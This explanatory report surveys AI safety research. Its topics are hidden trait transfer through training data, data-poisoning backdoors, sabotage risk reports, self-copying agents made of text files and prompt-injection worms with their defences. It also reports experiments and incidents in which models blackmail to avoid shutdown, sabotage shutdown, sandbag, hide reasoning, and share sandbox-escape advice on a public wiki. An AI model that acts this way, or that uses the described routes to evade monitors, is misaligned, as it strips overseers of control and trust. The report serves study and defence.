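Hubinger also outlines a test of whether a model could get a misaligned model past a company's safety checks. One instance writes a plan for doing this at a simulated company. Other instances carry it out in separate roles and can communicate only if they find a hidden way to do so, while an umpire decides how the company would respond. Human teams would play the same game to help set its difficulty, so that most unprepared teams fail and some well-prepared ones succeed. The main advantage of this test is that it would measure the whole plan, whereas testing whether a model can slip one bug past one reviewer leaves out most of the difficulty. Hubinger does not expect anyone to build the full test soon.

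### The sabotage risk reports

Anthropic's first sabotage risk report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, its models from the summer of 2025. It considered nine routes to a later catastrophe, including backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models. Anthropic argued that the overall risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

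METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion. METR's staff read an unredacted version and questioned Anthropic's employees, so they could check more than an ordinary reader. They found the argument about code backdoors sufficient. They also agreed that the risk was low for two related routes, poisoned training data and targeted sabotage of safety research, but found significant gaps in the information provided.

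METR had more doubts about whether the model could hide its aims. It thought Opus 4 might follow simple misaligned aims "instinctually", without stating them in its chain of thought, especially if training had put pressure on how that reasoning looked. Redwood Research later noted that Anthropic had exposed Opus 4's reasoning to the training signal, apparently because the company had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. METR also disputed Anthropic's view that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, since the pretence might mislead researchers about longer-term trends. It still thought hidden misalignment was unlikely in Opus 4, partly because earlier models had shown little sign of it and Opus 4's abilities were limited.

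Developers could not argue for long that a model was safe because its abilities were limited. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours, and METR put the figure for Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A safety case for these models must rely much more on monitoring and on evidence about what they are inclined to do. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from routes missing from its list as "low", but this rating covers something different from the "very low" rating for Opus 4, so comparing the two does not show how much the risk from AI-written code has grown.

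## Can traits pass to successors through training data?

A model can pass traits to successors trained on text it wrote, sometimes even when the text has no visible connection to the trait. This hidden transfer works best between models that start from the same weights, and the successor usually ends up with a weaker version of the trait. The transfer can happen without the model planning it, unlike the sabotage in Hubinger's scenario.

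### How one model's output becomes another's training data

Most transfer of traits through training data is deliberate. Developers use distillation mainly to give a model that is cheaper to run (the student) skills similar to those of another model (the teacher). They also have models write synthetic examples, such as solved problems or sample conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for safety training. Claude writes conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, then rewrites its own answers to fit the company's written principles. In tests designed to tempt models to misbehave, those trained on the rewritten answers did so about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without the rewriting.

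AI systems also write preference labels. A label records which of two answers to a prompt is better, and training then makes answers like the better one more likely. When a model does the labelling instead of people, its judgements shape what the next model learns.

Other transfers are accidental. People post AI-written text online, and developers later collect it with the rest of the web. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that this text has become indistinguishable from human writing, so developers often can't keep it out. Deliberate distillation can also give a student model habits its developers never wanted. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* studies this using a teacher model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, that often expresses negative emotion.

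### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a kind of accidental transfer that is much harder to see, which they called subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers told GPT-4.1 in its standing instructions that it loved owls. This model was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
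4. They trained a student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the answers and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for control students, whose teacher had no favourite. Training on lists of numbers therefore does not in itself explain the effect.

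The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. In another version, a misaligned teacher's student still gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that a student proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer failed when the student started from a different base model, for example when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers also destroyed the signal. If the numbers had contained a message any model could decode, Qwen would probably have picked it up too. The numbers seem to work mainly on a student whose weights respond to them in much the same way as the teacher's.

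### Why the starting weights matter

A made-up model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Its answer to a number prompt is u + v, and its preference for owls is v. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher on owls raises its v to 1, which also raises its answer to the number prompt to 1.

A student that starts from the same weights is trained to answer 1. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights affect the number answer equally, so both rise to 0.5, and the student acquires half the teacher's liking for owls by learning a number. In a different model, the number answer might depend on weights that don't affect its liking for owls, and the same training would leave that liking unchanged.

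Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let T be the teacher's small change in weights from the shared starting point, and S the student's first small training step. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to a change in each weight. Then, approximately,

S = c × JᵀJT, so T · S = c × |JT|²,

where c is a positive number that depends on the size of the step. T · S is positive if the two changes point partly in the same direction. Because a square cannot be negative, a small step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The step brings no movement towards the teacher only if JT is zero, meaning that the teacher's outputs on those prompts show no trace of its change.

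The theorem sets no minimum size for the effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the theorem also covers only the first step near the shared starting point, while real training takes many steps.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It could then recognise 55 per cent of real digits, compared with about 10 per cent by guessing.

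In a second run, the researchers removed the small part of each weight change that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy dropped to 10 per cent, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the transfer, at least in a tiny network. Removing that part offers little defence against an unknown trait, because the researchers had to know which trait to remove.

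### Transfer between different models

The theorem doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights, and researchers have since found some. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo repeated the number experiment with small open models, most with 160 million parameters. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

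| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared weights therefore help a great deal but are not essential. Even the small gains may overstate the practical risk, because the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language.

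Preferences cross between model families more easily in ordinary text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called phantom transfer, in which teacher models answered everyday questions and filters removed any answer that referred to the teacher's favourite subject. The preference still reached models from other families. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the text. People and AI judges could often spot these traces, so better filters might stop much of this kind of transfer.

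Traits can still pass to a student trained on filtered text if it also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a related test, excluding animal names from the probabilities removed most of the effect.

The risk is therefore highest when a new version and its teacher share the same base model. Training from fresh random weights should greatly weaken the signal hidden in numbers, but the new model can still learn habits from ordinary text.

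The training method matters as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Feng and colleagues found this only partly right. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model trained to prefer cats, a student model named cats 87 per cent of the time when they trained the smallest add-on, but only 3 per cent when they trained all the weights. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. A dataset that appears harmless in a small trial could therefore have an effect in a full training run.

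### Traits more complex than a favourite animal

Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Student models trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never on the others. This is more worrying than a preference for owls, because ordinary tests can easily miss a behaviour that appears only under one condition.

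They also altered a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated in a chess game it could not win honestly. Its students, again trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers cheated no more than the original.

In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. When the researchers used only the numbers, passing on the French habit took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the habit finished at 8.5 per cent. The students also shared a base model with their teachers. The researchers tried to pass a letter-counting skill from Qwen to a model from another family, but failed.

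The copying is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students tended to acquire not only the teacher's trait but also similar ones. Nobody has yet shown that a long-term goal or a hidden loyalty can pass through unrelated data. Dubiński and colleagues used simpler traits partly because long-term goals and hidden loyalties are hard to measure.

### Choosing and labelling instead of writing

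A model can also pass on a preference by selecting from text that already exists. Feng and colleagues tested a method that starts with a set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt p, a better answer r⁺ and a worse answer r⁻. The teacher scores each pair by how much an owl-loving instruction, s, shifts it towards the better answer:

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

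If the teacher assigns both answers equal probability without the instruction, but makes the better one twice as likely with it, then w = log 2, or about 0.69. If the instruction makes no difference, w is 0. The student trains only on high-scoring pairs. Under some training settings, students brought owls into unrelated stories, although nobody had changed an answer or a label. A model that writes the labels has even more control, because it also determines which answer counts as better.

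In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models with deliberately trained faults and taught them to answer related prompts consistently, using labels based on the models' own answers. This generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its score, but increased sycophancy, in which it tells users what they want to hear. Developers who train models on self-generated labels therefore have to check for each fault separately.

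### How much survives ten generations

Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through a chain of models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on text about owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the filtered lists, used that student as the next teacher, and repeated this until they had ten generations of students.

When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers always mentioned owls. The first generation of students did so 55.6 per cent of the time and the tenth 21.1 per cent, while the untrained model never did in 300 answers. The decline was much slower after the first step, which was also the only one where the training data switched from text about owls to numbers. If each generation had kept only 55.6 per cent of the previous rate, the tenth would have mentioned owls about 0.3 per cent of the time.

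These were favourable conditions. Every student started from the same Qwen weights, and the researchers chose two of their three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's answers passed the filter. In a separate chain, the teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers, so the filter discarded nearly everything and the trait died out.

A trait can also persist without showing in behaviour. When the researchers removed Qwen's default standing instruction, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still shifted in the teacher's direction. A safety test under the wrong conditions could miss such a trait.

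The chain preserved only a tendency, not a whole system. A student does not receive its teacher's memory files, credentials or harness, and it gets only part of the teacher's skill, as Hintze's tiny child model did.

### Data poisoning

Someone who controls a small part of the training data can also plant a behaviour directly, which is known as data poisoning. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

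In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed about the same as models grew. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

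A model that writes even a little of its successor's data could easily supply 250 documents, provided they got past the data filters. But producing gibberish is about as simple as a planted behaviour can be. The trigger was also a special phrase, so training on ordinary text did little to weaken the response. A planted goal would have to affect behaviour in many different situations, and much of the remaining training would counteract it.

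Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and another, introduced during fine-tuning, that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage. These tests bring the result closer to real safety problems, but each trigger still sets off one particular response. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

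### Writing about AI as training data

Changing a model's general tendencies probably takes far more text than planting a trigger. The best evidence comes from experiments on writing about AI, which enters training data through news, safety research and science fiction. A model may learn from it how an AI assistant is supposed to behave.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For two of them, about 1 per cent of the training text was extra documents, written by other AI models, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, a model designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. Some scenarios covered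 the same subjects as the extra documents, and others covered new ones.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Normal amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on writing about AI clearly changed the models' choices, and positive examples had a much larger effect than negative ones. The extra documents totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times as much text as the poisoned data used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model. Although the experiments measured different things, the gap suggests that instilling a broad tendency takes far more data than instilling a trigger.

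Much of the benefit lasted through post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model given extra positive documents chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on normal text. The model trained on more documents about bad AI also chose badly less often than the normal one, possibly because post-training can more easily correct behaviour a model has learned to represent. Other ways of adding negative documents caused a lasting increase in bad choices, so the experiment doesn't support a simple rule against writing about dangerous AI. It also measured choices between two written options, which may not predict what an agent would do.

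Anthropic's experiments tested behaviour closer to what agents do. They used a fictional scenario in which a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on AI-written documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

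Euronews (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming the original behaviour on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is plausible, especially since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. But stories that portray AI as good could reduce blackmail even if the internet text had not caused it.

### Degradation and the need for human data

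A line of models that learned only from one another's output would eventually deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose that one text in 1,000 contains a rare expression, and a model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the expression is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37 per cent.

If that happens, the successor never trains on the expression and can't pass it on. This can happen in every generation, so rare knowledge and unusual styles tend to disappear first. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, a model ends up producing the same token every time.

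Human data slows model collapse and may prevent it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the original data, but not when developers kept the original data and added the output to it. It also proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates in this way. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who think that accumulating data only delays collapse. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as collapse, since an error can stay below a limit and still be higher than it would be with human data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small share of synthetic data can cause deterioration, and that keeping a high enough proportion of real data is critical for stability.

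An AI system that tried to produce a long line of successors by itself would therefore need human text or some other outside check on its output. AI-written data can be useful if it is carefully selected, as Anthropic's rewritten answers show, but its developers supplied the principles that guided the rewriting.

Human data is less certain to remove an inherited trait. The poisoned models learned their trigger despite vast amounts of clean text, and Vo and colleagues leave open whether subliminal traits survive when developers mix data from many sources. They also describe a study of seven traits in which models repeatedly trained on their predecessors' writing. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the writing got worse. When models learn only from their predecessors, poor writing might therefore alert developers to a growing trait, but human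 data could keep the writing good enough that developers miss it.

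## Can an agent spread through prompts, memory and configuration without moving any weights?

An agent can spread without moving any weights as long as it can keep using a model that somebody else runs. Text in training data affects a model only after further training, but text in a prompt or a memory file takes effect as soon as an agent reads it. Some agents consist of little more than such files, so copying the files reproduces the agent. Nobody has documented an agent or an instruction that sustained its own spread this way outside a test.

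People often confuse three things that can spread through text. An agent can copy the files that define it and start the copy. A malicious instruction can pass between agents that already exist. People can also carry a persona, a character that a model plays, from one service to another.

### Agents made of text files

The usual example is OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a university group that runs several of these agents, explains what each of an agent's files does. One describes the agent's personality and values, another is its operating manual, and a third holds its long-term memory. Daily logs record what happened in each session. OpenClaw puts some of this text into the prompt automatically, and the operating manual includes an instruction to read the rest. The agent can edit all of these files. A scheduled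 "heartbeat" wakes the agent about every 30 minutes, so it can act when nobody is talking to it.

OpenClaw usually sends the prompt over the internet to a model running elsewhere and gets text back, and the agent's owner pays for the tokens. Some of the lab's agents use Claude and others use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. An agent can switch models and keep its files, but the result is a copy only in the looser sense.

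The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes. The smallest weights file in the earlier transfer table is 54 gigabytes, about a million times larger. At 10 megabits a second, the weights take 12 hours to transfer and the agent's files take 0.04 seconds. The rest of OpenClaw is free to download and runs on an ordinary, cheap server. File size and scarce processors, the two main obstacles to copying a large model, therefore don't prevent an agent from being copied this way.

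### The argument of "Personality Self-Replicators"

*Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026), a LessWrong post from March, gives the fullest account of this risk. It begins with a harmless case in which a user tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud provider. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files across and starts the second instance. The danger arises when no person controls the copy, perhaps because the owner has stopped paying attention.

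Existing models could already handle the technical steps, according to the post, so getting money is harder. Some hosting is free, and some owners give their agents a payment card. In the longer run, an agent would have to cover its costs through paid work, donations or fraud. People might also help, and at least one developer was already promoting a project to release self-replicating agents on purpose.

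Somebody must notice such an agent before shutting it down, and from outside it looks like any other web application that queries a language model. The hosting company could then close its server, the model provider could block its requests, or a payment company could freeze its money. Somebody could also exploit a security flaw in the harness. These measures work in easy cases, but an agent might move to another host, switch models or take payment in cryptocurrency. Moltbunker, a project that advertised servers where agents could run and copy themselves with no central gatekeeper, prompted the post. eggsyntax suspected that Moltbunker was a scam, and a commenter who looked into it found no working demonstration.

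The post lists scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power as the likely harms. It compares them to the harms of computer viruses, which cost a lot of money but do not threaten civilisation. Viruses can also be hard to get rid of. Police in eight countries took down the Emotet malware in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

The next step in the argument is selection. These agents edit their own files all the time, so copies soon differ. If some variants spread more, they become more common, and later agents may be both better at spreading and more inclined to do it. An agent could also redesign its files on purpose, which no virus or animal can do with its genes.

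One commenter expected the successful variants to make many cheap copies. An agent with enough money for 500 million tokens could give all of it to one copy, or 5 million tokens each to 100 copies. If each of the 100 independently had a 3 per cent chance (an invented figure) of becoming self-supporting, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The commenter also warned against suppressing most of the copies and then stopping, because the survivors would be the ones that resist suppression, as with an unfinished course of antibiotics. eggsyntax was more cautious and pointed out that many evolutionary lineages die out. Cheap copying does not ensure that each copy leaves more than one working successor on average.

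RepliBench included this kind of replication in 2025 under the label "API only", meaning the agent reaches its model through a provider's interface. The post credits RepliBench with describing the threat first.

### What the critics said

One commenter preferred the term "scaffolded system" to "personality", because an OpenClaw agent is a combination of code, memory, prompts and model, and because personas can replicate by other means. eggsyntax replied that people kept assuming the model had to be copied too, and that "personality" draws attention to the few files that do move. Both have a point, since "personality" describes what an agent has to copy, while "scaffolded system" also covers what the copy needs to run, which is where defenders can intervene.

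Other critics thought existing agents were far from being dangerous replicators. One who used OpenClaw for research said that an effective agent needed an expensive frontier model, and that the models were passive and kept asking for permission. Another reported that agents could not pass the tests websites use to block bots, so they would struggle to open accounts. A third had never seen a language model buy itself a web domain unprompted. Others noted that cryptocurrency payments leave a public trail, and that a growing population of agents would soon use up the money available to it.

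Some of these objections have weakened more than others. The account problem does not arise when an agent uses its owner's account, as in the post's example. Models are passive because of how companies train them, and anyone with an open-weight model can train the passivity out. The critic who raised this objection expected open-weight models to match the frontier models of March 2026 within six to nine months, which would make the risk much more serious. By October, GLM-5.2 could direct the whole replication process in Anthropic's simplified tests, so cost and passivity are weaker barriers than they were. The objection about money still stands, because no experiment has shown an agent paying for a growing number of copies from its own earnings.

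In the comments, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 per cent, leaving out scams started by people.

### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

An instruction can spread without any agent copying itself. Language models receive their owner's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, and they sometimes obey commands in the material. Security researchers call such commands prompt injections. A prompt injection can spread if it also gets the agent to pass it on.

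In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a worm that spreads through prompts, called Morris II after a 1988 computer worm. The researchers, from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA, according to Elgan in *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems*. Their targets were simple AI email assistants. A poisoned email could get an assistant to include the same text in its own messages, but the worm gained no lasting control of the assistant.

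Newer agents save text in files and read it again later, so an instruction can outlast the conversation that delivered it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. The instruction reached an agent through a web page, an add-on package or a direct message from another agent. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instruction in its configuration, carried it out after a restart and later passed it on. Across five models, 63 per cent of 2,250 trials succeeded. Add-on packages worked best, at 82 per cent, probably because agents normally follow the set-up steps that come with them.

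The infected agent could try up to three times in each trial, which made a large difference.

| Model behind the agent | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

On first attempts alone, the average is about 46 per cent. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the figures may not apply to agents that use those companies' models.

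The researchers also let infections spread along chains of up to five agents, using MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant model. Chains that spread through add-on packages averaged 4.8 hops, while those that spread through direct messages averaged 3.0. The direct messages didn't spread as far because each agent reworded the instruction and gradually weakened it, so an order from a coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a peer.

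Zhang and colleagues then estimated how fast the instruction would spread among 40,000 agents. Assuming that each infected agent meets five others per cycle, they calculated that it would infect 2.0 to 4.2 of them, depending on the model. This result depends mostly on the assumed number of contacts. With one contact per cycle, the figure would be below one for every model, and an agent would have to stay infected for several cycles to infect one other on average. The researchers expect slower spread in the real world, where messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice an odd request.

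Their tests of defences are more useful. The strictest written warnings they found in public OpenClaw templates cut the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. Blocking the agents' use of system commands stopped the harmful action, but the agents still saved the instruction and passed it on almost as often as before. Only a sandbox, which discards an agent's file changes at the end of each session, kept the instruction from being saved and so ended its spread. None of the 82 public configuration files the team could read had the sandbox switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical users, but users have an obvious reason to leave a sandbox off, because it also prevents an agent from making useful lasting changes to its own instructions.

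### Crossing from one harness to another

A worm that works only on OpenClaw can't infect agents on other frameworks. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three agent frameworks, whose names they withheld while the makers fixed the flaws. A program that analysed the source code found 31 places where an agent could save text that would later enter its prompt. In the experiments, one message started a chain of three infections that crossed between frameworks, with no human action after the first step. The instruction needed no changes for each framework because every agent could read a shared channel.

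The study is good evidence that such a chain is possible, but it is a weak basis for estimating how often one would succeed. Many of its results are recorded only as yes or no. The two models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but both were already old when the study appeared in May 2026.

The proposed defence, RTW-A, rests on the order of events. Saving a hostile text does no damage in itself. The trouble comes when an agent later reads the text into its prompt and then does something risky, such as sending a message or changing its configuration:

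hostile text saved → text read into the prompt → risky action.

RTW-A breaks the sequence in one of two places. If a file contains text from an untrusted source, the harness refuses to load it into the prompt of an agent that can take risky actions. If the agent has to read something untrusted, such as a web page, the harness then blocks it from taking those actions. RTW-A also seals configuration files and checks what may enter memory. Zha and Wang prove that no instruction can complete the sequence under these rules, as long as the harness checks every read and treats everything an exposed agent writes as untrusted.

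The proof holds only if those conditions are met, and the rules could block useful work. Applied strictly, they would stop an assistant from answering a stranger's email, because replying means sending a message after reading untrusted text. Zha and Wang report that ordinary work continued in their tests, but they tested the defence on only one of the three frameworks and did not publish its effect on speed.

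### Ideas that spread by persuasion

An instruction can also spread without posing as a routine setting. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs that agents adopt and pass on to others, ranging from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. They used an AI model to produce many versions of each message and kept those that spread best. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project and one began with the belief. Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 could adopt the belief in AI supremacy, but those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not.

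In the other setting, agents met in pairs and forgot the conversation afterwards, so a belief survived only if an agent wrote it into its files. Some messages lasted for ten hops with their content mostly intact. Others spread just as well but changed. One about America's technological dominance became a remark about depending on a common type of processor and operating system. This is a small example of the selection that eggsyntax described, and it suggests that a text may keep spreading long after it has stopped serving its author's purpose.

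A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune to mind viruses, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded against the warnings tested in *AgentWorm*. This is probably because a warned agent can easily recognise a call to join a movement, while a request to update a settings file looks like normal work. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk of mind viruses "real but currently limited", which seems fair for calls to join a movement.

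Some spreading instructions can get models from the leading companies to copy them. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks, had produced prompt injections that got agents to copy the injected text into outgoing emails and files. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and research versions of GPT-5.4-mini. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) points out that the published examples show one agent reproducing the text in a simulation, not the text passing from agent to agent.

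### Personas that people carry

In 2025 some users of GPT-4o came to believe that the model had "awakened" as a particular character. These characters encouraged users to share the prompts that had produced them, and other users ran those prompts on the same model. Because people did all the copying, a character could spread without a server, money or hacking skill, as long as some readers found its text moving.

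*Persona self replication experiment*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, describes how OpenAI ended this wave. The company trained its models not to support such characters, sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat service despite protests. The prompts are still online, but they generally don't recreate the same character on other models, because a persona depends on the weights as well as the text.

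The post also reports an attempt to get round this dependence. The researchers first trained a version of GPT-4o that readily adopted an awakened persona. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona specified what a successor should keep, and the two models wrote 50 conversations to match. The researchers then trained an ordinary GPT-4o on those conversations. Without any prompt, this successor preferred the awakened identity to six alternatives by 1.38 points on a scale from −2 to 2, whereas ordinary GPT-4o had rated it 1.08 points below them. When the first model and its successor both had the persona's prompt, the first could pick out its own answers only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

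That recognition test is weak support for faithful copying. With only 50 questions, the true rate could be about 44 to 71 per cent. The original also classified answers from an untrained GPT-4o with the same prompt as its own 78 per cent of the time, so the test is little help in measuring what the training added. Transfer to Llama, a model from another company, raised the preference only from 0.25 to 0.42 points. The researchers also supplied the training access and ran every step, and the result was a successor with new weights, made through training data. A persona that had to do all this alone would need many of the same resources as any other replicator.

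### The provider's power to stop it

An agent made of text files stops working when it can no longer get responses from its model. If all the copies use one account, the provider can disable them by closing it. If each copy has its own account, the provider has to find every one among the tens of trillions of tokens that such companies process each day. That is difficult, but much easier than finding stolen weights on unknown machines, because every copy has to keep contacting the provider to run. The end of the GPT-4o personas shows how much power a company has over something that runs well only on a model it controls.

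A copy banned by one provider could move to another. Its files would still load, but a different model might follow them badly or refuse. As long as only a few companies sold models good enough for long tasks, those companies could together block most copies.

Open-weight models remove much of this control. Many companies can host the same model, so a copy could change provider without changing its behaviour. It could eventually rent a processor and run the model itself. It would then need weights and hardware, like the replicators in the earlier experiments, but it could download the weights instead of stealing them. The worm that Guan and colleagues built already combined the two approaches, copying its model only to the stronger machines. eggsyntax expects the two threats to merge as models improve.

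### Cases outside the laboratory

The nearest thing to a spreading instruction in public use appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in early 2026 and has since lost nearly all its momentum. Within days of the launch, an agent founded a religion called Crustafarianism. To become a prophet, other agents had to run a script that changed their own configuration files. The law firm Baker Botts' article *What is OpenClaw and why should you care* describes this as a self-replicating payload that happened to be harmless. That description fits only if converts went on to recruit others, and it was hard to tell how many of the posts on Moltbook people had written.

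A more serious case involved OpenAI's own agents, probably during internal testing. Over six weeks they posted about 18,000 messages on a public German wiki, including test answers and advice for other agents on getting round their restrictions, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). When an administrator began deleting the pages, the agents made backups, as 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) reports. The messages therefore persisted and could influence later agents without any change to weights. But OpenAI was running the agents, and the messages did not start new ones, so if the company had stopped its tests, no OpenAI agents would have been left to read them.

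## What happens when an AI system helps decide which versions are retired?

An AI system that helps decide which versions are retired can keep a version that people would have withdrawn, or delete one they would have gone back to. In experiments since 2024, models have sabotaged their own shutdown, protected other models from deletion and locked rival agents out of shared machines. Researchers disagree about how much these results show about ordinary use, because a clearer instruction can cut the rate of such behavior from about 90% to zero.

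### How companies promote, roll back and withdraw versions

A company that updates a model usually has several candidates, such as checkpoints from the same training run. It tests them and promotes one, meaning that version starts to serve users. Many companies first send the new version a small share of the traffic, perhaps 1 per cent, and increase the share if errors and complaints stay low. If errors or complaints rise, the company rolls back by returning users to the earlier version. Once the new version has proved reliable, the company withdraws the old one, often after giving customers notice. It may then delete the old version's weights, which is the only step it cannot reverse.

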